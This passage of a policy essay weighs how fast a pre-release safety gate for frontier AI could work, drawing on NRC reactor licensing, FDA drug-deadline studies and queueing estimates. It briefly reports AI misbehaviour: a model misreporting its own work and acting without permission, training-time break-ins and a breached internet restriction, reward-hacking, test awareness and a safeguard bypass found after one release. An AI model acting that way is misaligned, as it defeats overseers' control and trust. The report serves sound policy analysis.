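Ho Nieh, who became chairman of the NRC in January 2026, told senators that there would be "no rubber-stamping" and that every licensed reactor would get a rigorous review. He did not directly say how the agency would judge whether data from other departments was valid. FedScoop reported that the agency added a passage to its final rule on reusing such data saying that safety standards would not change, and that the agency said the rule does not delegate any of the agency's functions or let it skip an independent review.

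The NRC defends its speed by saying it now does the work differently. Commissioner Douglas Weaver said it was "not simply doing the same old way" with fewer people. Officials told GAO that new methods could reduce staffing needs by about 300 full-time posts. In September 2026 the agency approved construction of the first BWRX-300, a small reactor, after 14 months, four months ahead of schedule. It had once estimated 36 months for such a permit.

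Past reviews partly support this defence. The NRC had grown to about 4,000 employees by 2010 and still took nearly four years to license the two Vogtle reactors. Kemmerer's review was ahead of schedule before the presidential order.

Neither side has shown whether the fast reviews were thorough. The critics have shown that officials applied pressure and that commissioners feared for their jobs, but they have not identified a reactor that the NRC approved against its reviewers' judgement. The agency has shown that it can finish early, but it could also do that by approving applications without scrutiny. Better evidence would be a published list, for each fast review, of the applications that staff sent back, the conditions they imposed and the parts of the design that the company had to alter. The plants' second review, for their operating licences, will also provide evidence. If that review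 at Kemmerer finds basic faults that staff could have seen in 2025, the first one was too light.

### Drug deadlines and later safety problems

The FDA has worked to deadlines long enough for researchers to compare its decisions with what happened to patients. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

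Carpenter, the political scientist, studied the effect of the deadlines with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2008). They found that approvals bunched in the weeks just before the deadlines. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time, and counted three kinds of later problems.

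| Later event | Odds ratio, as first published | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a label | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stopped selling at least one form or dose | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 means that if 1% of the comparison drugs were withdrawn, about 5% of the drugs approved just before a deadline would be. The intervals are very wide because few drugs are withdrawn, and a few more or fewer withdrawals would change the result a good deal.

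FDA staff wrote to the journal that the data contained errors and that the agency's records did not support the finding. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data and maintained that the link remained. The figures in the table predate that correction, so they are best read as the study's original claims.

Later research has mostly supported this finding. In 2012, Carpenter and other colleagues used more data and again found more withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts among drugs approved just before a deadline. Downing and colleagues (2017) examined 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third had a safety problem after approval that led to a withdrawal, a boxed warning or a public safety notice. Such events were 1.9 times as frequent for products approved close to their deadline as for other products.

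The same study found that products reviewed in less than 200 days had later problems at about half the rate of the others. This is evidence against the idea that speed itself makes a review careless. A drug approved in six months with time to spare may have had clear evidence and few difficulties. The worrying drugs are those that reviewers were still working on as the deadline approached.

#### What the comparison can show about cause

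Products approved in the last weeks before a deadline could have more safety problems because the deadline made reviewers drop questions they would otherwise have pursued. But the same pattern could appear even if deadlines did no harm, because reviewers finish easy cases early and take until the last weeks on hard ones, which are more likely to involve a hidden danger.

Comparing drugs approved just before a deadline with those approved just after is useful because both groups had slow reviews, but the groups may still differ. Reviewers may let a deadline pass because they have found a problem, and the drug then goes on sale with a strong warning already on its label. Fewer warnings need to be added later, so the drug looks safer in the data. That would be a benefit of the extra time, but it wouldn't mean the drug itself was less dangerous.

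In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) found that regulators in several countries approved more drugs in December, at the ends of months and before major holidays, and that these drugs had more serious side effects afterwards. These dates have nothing to do with any particular drug, so the pattern is better evidence that haste causes the harm. However, reviewers still choose which files to clear first, and might push through the doubtful ones. A conclusive test would assign longer and shorter deadlines at random, but no regulator seems likely to agree to it.

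For other regulators, the research supports the fairly modest lesson that a deadline can distort decisions still pending when it arrives. It does not support the idea that a review must take a year to be genuine.

### Two kinds of mistake

A regulator can approve something harmful, or it can delay or refuse something beneficial. Extra review time makes the first mistake less likely but the second more likely, so the right length depends on how much reviewers are likely to find in each month of work.

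A hypothetical product would bring $10 million of benefit a month if it is sound, but it has a 5% chance of a hidden flaw that would cost $1 billion. Each month of testing has a 30% chance of finding the flaw if it exists. The first month of testing is worth 0.05 × 0.30 × $1 billion, or $15 million. The expected cost of waiting is 0.95 × $10 million, or $9.5 million, so the regulator should test.

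If the first month of review finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 3.6%. A second month is then worth about $10.7 million and costs $9.6 million, so it is still just worthwhile. If the second month also finds nothing, the chance falls to 2.5%. A third month would be worth $7.5 million and cost $9.7 million, so the regulator should stop and approve the product. If the regulator gave twice as much weight to the harm from a flaw, the same calculation would justify four months of review instead of two.

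There are reasonable arguments for such a weighting. Investors in a reactor chose to accept the risk of delay, but the people harmed by an accident did not choose to be put at risk. Deaths and the contamination of a town cannot be undone, while a delayed product can usually still go on sale. A disaster can also destroy public confidence in products that are safe, as has happened more than once in the nuclear industry.

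Regulators also have a less respectable reason for caution, which is to avoid blame. When a regulator approves something harmful, the victims can be identified and legislators hold hearings, but when it holds back a drug that would have saved lives, nobody can identify most of the patients who died waiting. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore ask for too much evidence, even by the standards of someone who thinks harm should count double. Executive Order 14300 accuses the NRC of a version of this. According to S&P Global, the order asserts that the agency's structure and staffing do not fit Congress's directive not to "unduly restrict the benefits of nuclear power".

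Fees and political pressure can push a regulator toward approval just as hard as other pressures push it toward delay. An agency whose budget, deadlines and leaders' jobs depend on approvals will give too much weight to the harm of delay. This creates the danger of a rubber stamp, and a long review does little to protect against it.

### What keeps a short review real

The most obvious requirement is that officials have a power to refuse that they can actually use. The NRC used it on Oklo, a small company, for a reason that was easy to document. The FAA had the same power over Boeing and did not use it in 2017, so the power alone is not enough. NRC commissioners still have the power by law, but since 2025 they have had reason to think that using it could end their careers. Giving them fixed terms that a president cannot cut short would make an 18-month review more credible than adding six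 months of reading would.

Reviewers also need to see the evidence itself, including what the applicant would prefer not to mention. Because the NRC asked Oklo for its method as well as its result, it could tell that the accident analysis was missing. The FAA's summary of MCAS was out of date, and the agency depended on Boeing to say so. FDA reviewers usually reanalyse trial data from scratch, which is one reason they can review a drug quickly without relying on the company's account. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress required aircraft manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gave the FAA more control over which company employees act on its behalf.

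Reviewers need expertise to interpret evidence, and a shorter review makes that expertise matter more because they have less time to learn. Suppose an agency halves its review time and loses a sixth of its staff. If each reviewer carries as many applications as before and gives them the same share of the working week, each application gets about 58% fewer hours. The agency can make up the difference by dropping questions that never mattered to safety, as the NRC says it is doing. But identifying those questions takes experience, and the NRC has been losing its most experienced people. Hiring outsiders or borrowing the applicant's engineers can fill the gap, though the FAA's experience with Boeing shows how dangerous it can be when nobody on the regulator's side understands the new part.

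Finally, silence must not count as approval. When Kelsey was reviewing thalidomide, US law allowed a company to start selling a drug 60 days after it applied unless the FDA objected. She kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. If the reviewer had been less stubborn, or on leave, the drug could have gone on sale without anyone approving it. Congress abolished the rule in 1962.

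If US law had treated a reactor licence as granted after 18 months, with no allowance for pauses, Oklo would have had its licence on 11 September 2021 without ever supplying the accident analysis. The NRC would probably have refused the application before that date to prevent this.

The order enforces its deadlines for the NRC by limiting the fees the agency can recover, as POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) explains. A late review therefore loses the NRC money but does not give the applicant a licence. The agency can stop the losses by approving a weak application or by refusing it, and its choice will depend on whether its commissioners can withstand the consequences of refusing.

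## Whether a gate could keep pace with AI releases

According to the third premise of the mismatch argument, a gate for AI would take about as long as the gates for reactors and medicines. Whether it would depends on how much of the work in those reviews an AI review would also require.

### What would fill the months

Most of the years it takes to develop a new medicine go into producing evidence, because the company has to wait to see how patients fare. An AI developer can run many copies of a model through a test at once and often has results within days, but some evidence takes longer. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four outside organisations assess its models during training and internal use. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They will examine whether models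 could secretly work against their developer's intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it.

Apollo's team will spend 3,600 hours on its study if each member works 150 hours a month. That is less than 2% of the rough estimate for the NRC's review of NuScale's reactor, though the study covers only one of the questions a regulator would ask. The study's four months are about twice OpenAI's median interval between flagship models, but such studies can overlap. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* reports that OpenAI expects several outside evaluations to run in parallel, some for weeks or months.

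Reviewers would then have to read the evidence and check it. Anthropic wrote in 2024 that a full safety case for an AI system "could easily be hundreds of pages long". A reviewer who read five pages an hour would finish 500 pages in 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks. Checking takes longer, because reviewers who don't want to rely on the company's account must repeat its most important tests.

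Rounds of questions took up much of NuScale's 41-month review, and an AI review would have them too. A developer could answer many questions by running another test overnight, but correcting a fault may require more training. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's tests found GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and that it pressed on with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI cancelled the release and planned further training on the same base model. It released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months later. By comparison, NOPSEMA allows an operator up to 180 days to rewrite a failed safety case.

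Regulators would mostly not need hearings or environmental reviews for an AI model, because it has no site that requires an evacuation plan or a groundwater study. The law could still cause delays if Congress required hearings or if companies or their opponents went to court.

Reviewers' unfamiliarity with what they are reviewing would certainly delay an AI regulator too. The NRC certified the AP1000 much faster than the AP600 partly because some reviewers had worked on both. AI reviewers would benefit less from past reviews, because each generation of models can do things the last one could not. They also lack an agreed standard for how safe a model must be, and writing one could take years. Those years would not count in any company's review if the government wrote the standard before the first application, but rewriting the rules partway through a review can prolong it, as happened with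 the ESBWR's certification.

Review times in other industries therefore suggest that an AI review is much more likely to take weeks or a few months than several years, provided the rules exist first and the regulator has enough staff. This forecast also assumes that reviewers know what to test for, which is less certain.

### Where drug-style approval fits AI badly

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) compares the conditions that make drug approval workable with those in frontier AI. The two main obstacles they see are enforcing the rules on testing and development and, perhaps more important, the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk.

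Drug reviewers know roughly which harms to look for. Many medicines strain the liver, for example, and decades of research have produced standard measurements of liver damage and good estimates of how often it happens. Trials include enough patients for ordinary statistics to apply. With AI, nobody can assign a probability to some harms, and others have not occurred to anyone. Red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, mainly finds failures that testers imagine in advance. Carpenter and Ezell compare it to the stress tests that financial institutions ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

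An AI model is also harder to define as a product than a drug, which is a particular molecule. A customer can retrain a model on new data or connect it to software tools, and either change may make it more dangerous. Companies that deploy models often didn't build them, and may know too little about them to test them properly.

A regulator also cannot easily see what testing has happened. Drug trials involve registers, hospitals and outside statisticians, whereas an AI developer can test a model and discard the results without anyone outside the company knowing. Governments in the United States employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and nothing similar exists for AI. Even drug companies do not fully comply. They had promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008 and had completed only 26 of them five years later.

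Carpenter and Ezell stress that this is not an "impossibility result". Approval could work if training the best models remains too expensive for all but a few large companies, because regulators can watch a few companies and detect enormous training runs from the computing power they use. A company that expects to seek many future approvals also has a reason to be honest about the current one. Governments could start with registration and reporting, and add a veto as testing improves. US drug law developed that way, starting in 1906 without a veto over most medicines, adding review before sale in the 1930s and requiring proof of effectiveness in 1962. They acknowledge that, with this gradual approach, a catastrophe might happen before regulators have learned enough.

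Some of this has changed since 2024. Government institutes have tested dozens of models, and developers publish long safety reports. The leading US companies are few and well known. But the central difficulty remains that a test will miss dangers it wasn't designed to detect, however long it lasts. This is a reason to monitor models after release and to be able to withdraw them, but not much of a reason for a longer review beforehand.

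AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) suggests that the FDA's method suits finished applications, where testers can check whether a product does a particular job safely, but may be unworkable for the general-purpose models underneath. The institute thinks regulators might learn more about regulating those models from the way financial regulators treat risks to the whole banking system. Applications would be easier to review than models, but there would be vastly more of them. China handles this by letting applications reuse the registration of the model they run on.

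### The staff needed to avoid a queue

Even a short review can mean a long wait if the regulator has too few people. Suppose developers submit 30 models a year, about twice the rate at which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together released flagship models from August 2025 to November 2026. The higher figure allows for cheaper models and other companies. Submissions arrive at random, and each review takes one team ten calendar days on average, though some take longer than others.

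With one team, the standard formula from queueing theory is:

average wait = S × u ÷ (1 − u)

Here S is the average length of a review and u is the share of time the team is busy. Thirty reviews of ten days fill 300 of the year's 365 days, so u is 0.82. The average wait before a review starts is 10 × 0.82 ÷ 0.18, or about 46 days. Including the ten-day review, a developer waits an average of about 56 days for an answer, which happens to match OpenAI's median interval between flagship releases.

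With two teams sharing a single queue, the formula becomes:

average wait = S × u² ÷ (1 − u²)

Each team is now busy 41% of the time, so the average wait is 10 × 0.17 ÷ 0.83, or about two days. The developer gets an answer after 12 days on average instead of 56.

| | One team | Two teams |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time each team is busy | 82% | 41% |
| Average wait before the review starts | 46 days | 2 days |
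| Average time from submission to answer | 56 days | 12 days |
| Submissions that take longer than 30 days | 59% | 8% |

Both formulas assume that submissions are independent of one another and that review lengths follow an exponential distribution, in which short reviews are common and very long ones are rare. If every review took exactly ten days, the average wait with one team would be half as long, at 23 days. If review lengths varied as assumed but submissions rose from 30 to 35 a year, the average wait would eventually exceed 230 days. If reviews averaged ten working days instead of ten calendar days, one team would fall further behind each year, because it would have 300 days of work to fit into about 250 working days.

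Real submissions might also arrive in clusters. The three flagship models of November 2026, for example, would have occupied both teams and left one company waiting.

The illustration shows that a regulator can answer quickly only if it has staff who are idle part of the time. Each team is busy less than half the time, so an official looking for savings would propose merging them, but merging them would more than quadruple the average time to an answer. The teams could use the time between reviews to develop tests or follow models still in training.

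Reviews would cost little compared with those in other industries. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, proposes that Congress give CAISI at least $100 million a year. Divided among 30 submissions, that would be $3.3 million each, a small fraction of what NuScale expected to pay the NRC to review one reactor design. Hiring staff would be harder than funding the reviews, as it already is for CAISI.

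### How far the frontier moves during a review

A model may also fall behind newer ones while the regulator examines it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time that skilled people take to do it.

Estimates differ on how fast this length doubles. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put the doubling time at 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days over the whole period since 2019. A correction in March lowered some recent models' results by up to 20%. In May, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated 4.2 months, using a stricter version of METR's measure that requires models to succeed 80% of the time. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put it at roughly four months. The next table uses four months as its middle case and shows how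 many times longer the tasks would become during reviews of three lengths.

| Length of review | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every four months | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 90 days | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 18 months | 71 | 23 | 7 |

Each figure in the middle column is 2 raised to the power of the review's length divided by the doubling time. For an 18-month review and a four-month doubling time, the exponent is 4.5 and the result is about 23.

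The figures for 18 months are the least reliable, because they assume that the trend will continue for that long. METR also warned in May that it could not reliably measure models beyond 16 hours with its existing tasks, and the best models had already reached that length. A model that can do tasks 23 times as long is also not necessarily 23 times as useful or dangerous.

Even so, the table shows a difference between short and long reviews that is missing from the fourth premise. If every model had to wait 30 days, the public would always be using models slightly behind the best that developers had, but progress would continue at the same rate, a month late. If every model had to wait 18 months, as a reactor design does, the public would be using models that their developers had surpassed long before.

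Some results of a review go out of date faster than others. If testers find that a model can help someone make a weapon, that remains true six months later, as long as nobody changes the model. But keeping the model off the market may be less useful by then, because other models might give the same help. A developer may also be tempted to keep improving the model during a long review. If it does, the reviewers will have examined a version that nobody will use.

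### Moving the review away from the release date

A regulator could do much of its reviewing before a model is finished or after it goes on sale, and could also vary how many people get access at first. The fourth premise depends on all the reviewing happening between those two dates.

#### A long review of the developer and a short one of each model

Offshore regulators accept a safety case for a platform and then examine only significant changes to it. An AI regulator could do the same. It might spend six months reviewing a developer's general safety case, which would set out how the company tests models, which results would stop a release and who can overrule the safety staff. It would then spend ten days on each new model, confirming that the model fits the general case and repeating the most important tests. A developer that released six models a year would wait six months once, and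 ten days each time after that.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) includes training, fine-tuning and adding safeguards among the activities that a safety case can justify, so a case for a whole process fits the concept well. But in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) tie the argument to deployment in a given context, so a model that customers use in a new way may need a new argument even if it is otherwise much like the previous model.

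This arrangement could miss a danger that is new in a particular model. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after GPT-6 Astra, and the newer model was worse in at least two respects. A regulator that relied on OpenAI's approved procedures would have needed OpenAI to report the decline, just as the FAA depended on Boeing for the 737 MAX. During the short check, the regulator therefore has to run its own tests on the version the developer intends to release, and have the power to call for a full review if the results are worse or the model reaches a new level of capability.

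GPT-6.1 Astra is also evidence that a quick check can be meaningful. OpenAI cancelled the model because of its test results, 25 days after releasing its predecessor. The testers knew the model family well and had full access, and a regulator would need nearly the same knowledge and access.

#### Permission to continue training

The Hugging Face break-in and the September breach of an internet restriction both happened during testing or training, before any release gate would have applied. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim yet.

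OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* accepts that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. Carpenter and Ezell wrote in 2024 that a drug sits harmlessly on a shelf if it fails its trials, but that someone could steal an unreleased model and use it. They asked whether large training runs might need approval too.

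On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed a similar gate for developers, including itself. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. A model trained this way can learn to cheat if cheating earns the reward. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings unexpected complexity.

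The proposed documentation would cover quite specific precautions. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists several:

- cleaning the training data and penalising models that cheat
- tracking whether a model recognises that it is being tested, with limits beyond which training must stop
- attacking the company's own containment systems to find gaps
- keeping records of what AI agents do in a form that nobody can alter
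- monitoring agents live, with a system that can pause a run automatically

By 18 November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to employee use, and another before it reached customers. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the new requirements slow its releases. Tighter controls had already delayed it in August, when it had to rebuild the systems in which it trains models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the new monitoring also added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. A developer that takes the risks of training seriously will therefore lose some time even without a regulator.

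OpenAI's reviews resemble the hold points in a British nuclear project, except that the company decides whether to go on. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the leaders. The four outside organisations can publish what they find but cannot stop a training run. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

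If a regulator held this power instead, it could examine evidence over months without delaying a release by as long. If inspectors followed a five-month training run throughout, they might need only two weeks at the end to test the finished model, since they would already know where its weaknesses were likely to be. The FDA's rolling submissions save time in the same way, but in both cases the savings are limited because the most important evidence arrives last.

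Granting permission during training leaves the later stages unchecked. After an inspection, a developer can still change the model's behaviour by training it further or altering its safeguards. Inspectors also see how the model behaves when the developer uses it, but learn little about what millions of other people will ask it to do. Inspectors who spend months inside a company may also come to see things as its staff do, a well-known problem in the supervision of banks and aircraft factories.

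#### Access in stages

A regulator could ask for less evidence before a small release than before a large one. A few hundred vetted organisations might get a model after a brief check, and the public some weeks later. Sexton wants defenders of critical infrastructure to have access first, so they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. He also wants any block on a model to be time-limited and, where possible, reversible.

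The most demanding review should come before a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer cannot take them back afterward. But the US government's voluntary framework does not cover open models.

Staged access gives the regulator more time while delaying the first users less. But theft or careless use within the first group can still cause harm. A small group of vetted users is also unlikely to find everything the public will. Sexton writes that within three days of Fable 5's release, another company had found a way around its safeguards and told government officials, who had not taken part in the earlier safety evaluations. That discovery led to the export controls. Weeks of limited access might have exposed the weakness more quietly if the first group had included the right people.

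### Rivals outside the gate

Castro argues that a US gate would burden American companies while foreign developers kept releasing models, including open-weight ones that anyone could download. He compares it to restricting encryption in mainstream American products, which would do little to keep encryption from determined criminals.

The comparison with encryption software holds for models that already exist abroad. It is weaker for the best models, because training a frontier model takes enormous computing power, whereas a few skilled programmers can write encryption software. How much a gate can achieve therefore depends on how far the models outside it lag behind those it covers.

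In September 2026 Xiaomi said, according to SiliconANGLE, that its open-weight model MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3 on Artificial Analysis's index, ahead of the other open-weight models it cited. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58. Open-weight models were clearly behind, but the gap in points does not show how many months they need to catch up.

If the lag is six months, a 30-day gate would still let the reviewed American models reach customers five months before an open-weight model of equal ability appeared. Defenders could use those months to fix weaknesses the new model had exposed. With an 18-month gate, the open-weight equivalent would arrive a year before the reviewed model, and the gate would lead people to download a model nobody had reviewed. Castro's objection is therefore very strong if review takes as long as a reactor licence, but fairly weak if it takes a month.

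Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants the United States to respond to foreign competition by blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cutting off remote access to data centres and protecting model weights from theft, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). He hopes this would preserve enough of a lead for American companies to be careful. He also wants stricter measures against distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. If foreign developers depend heavily on distillation, delaying an American release would delay them as well.

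Within the United States, a gate would hold back a company's rivals as well as the company itself. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI has cited the competitive disadvantage of its September pause as a reason for common standards.

Carpenter and Ezell add a historical reason to doubt that strict regulation always puts a country at a disadvantage. European drug regulators once asked for less evidence than the FDA, but they later moved towards the American standard, and many observers now consider them stricter. However, drug companies had to meet each market's rules to sell there, whereas people can download an AI model from abroad without it going through customs.

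### Delay as a cost and as a purpose

The people arguing about a gate disagree about its length partly because they disagree about whether delay is bad.

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying an AI model could do more harm than delaying a drug, because the model might have helped with medicine, cybersecurity and most other work. For comparison, the essay cites estimates that delays to beta blockers led to thousands of deaths a year. The FDA first approved the beta blocker propranolol in 1968, three years after Europe did, and did not approve it for high blood pressure until 1978.

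How much people lose when a model is delayed depends on what they can use in the meantime. Patients without beta blockers sometimes had no good substitute for years, whereas customers waiting for a new AI model can usually keep using the previous one. On the four-month estimate, a 30-day gate would shorten the tasks that customers' models could do by about one-sixth. With an 18-month delay, the loss would be very large and the comparison with beta blockers would be fair.

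Castro also warns that large companies can afford lawyers and withstand delays, while start-ups and university laboratories can't. A rule that covered only the most capable models would spare most of these smaller organizations, since few could afford to train one. But a small developer that found a cheap way to reach the frontier would face the same procedure as OpenAI with a fraction of the staff. Castro would rather give CAISI more money for voluntary testing and make computer systems harder to attack, because attackers were exploiting weak software long before frontier models existed. Governments could do both and also run a gate.

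Sexton supports a mandatory gate but does not want to slow AI development. He notes that the White House can already stop a release, as it did with Fable 5, and he wants a predictable procedure for answering the question "Is this model safe to release?" He nevertheless accepts much of the argument that regulators are too slow to keep pace with AI releases, writing that agencies such as the FDA can take years or even decades. The article he cites is about a sunscreen ingredient that people in Europe and Asia had used for years, so it is weak evidence of how long a well-funded agency would need to review an AI model.

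His alternative to CAISI is private verification companies, licensed by the government and paid by the developers they examine. They could hire more freely and might be harder for a White House to pressure. Sexton warns that they could end up approving whatever the developers who pay them submit, and that they would have more trouble getting classified information.

A third group wants AI development to slow down. On 30 November 2026, in the second part of his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei set out five principles for legislation. They include government power to block unsafe models and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successors. Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes him comparing the wait to a "control rod", the part of a reactor that slows the nuclear reaction. With a doubling time of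 four months, the wait would last half to three-quarters of a doubling.

The wait would apply to a model's use in AI research and would not itself delay a public release. Its effect on the pace of progress is hard to predict, because researchers could keep using older models while they waited for the new one. Anthropic plans to try a much shorter wait of 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

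Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's behaviour. Its shares rose about 9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence of how a delay affects a company, but investors did not seem to expect six weeks to do serious harm.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the size of AI's risks depends largely on the choices of the people who build and govern it, but he opposes a complete halt, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable. Representative Greg Casar thinks slowing down is not enough. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Casar wrote in response, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." He and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to do so.

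OpenAI has moved part of the way towards Amodei's position. In September its head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). On 30 November the company proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before going beyond each limit. The first limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model is doing. The wait would therefore depend on progress in safety research, and nobody could say in advance how long it would be. Two of the leading developers are thus asking for a version of the uncertainty that companies dislike most about the FDA and the NRC.

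Congress may not agree. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals were received coolly outside Anthropic.

The fourth premise is not an objection to a gate for people who want AI development to slow down, because holding back releases is part of their aim. But a gate at release is a poor way to slow development, because a developer can keep training better models and using them internally while the public waits. The gap between the company's models and those available to everyone else would then widen. A limit on training or internal use would slow development more directly, and it would also cover the stage at which the 2026 incidents happened.
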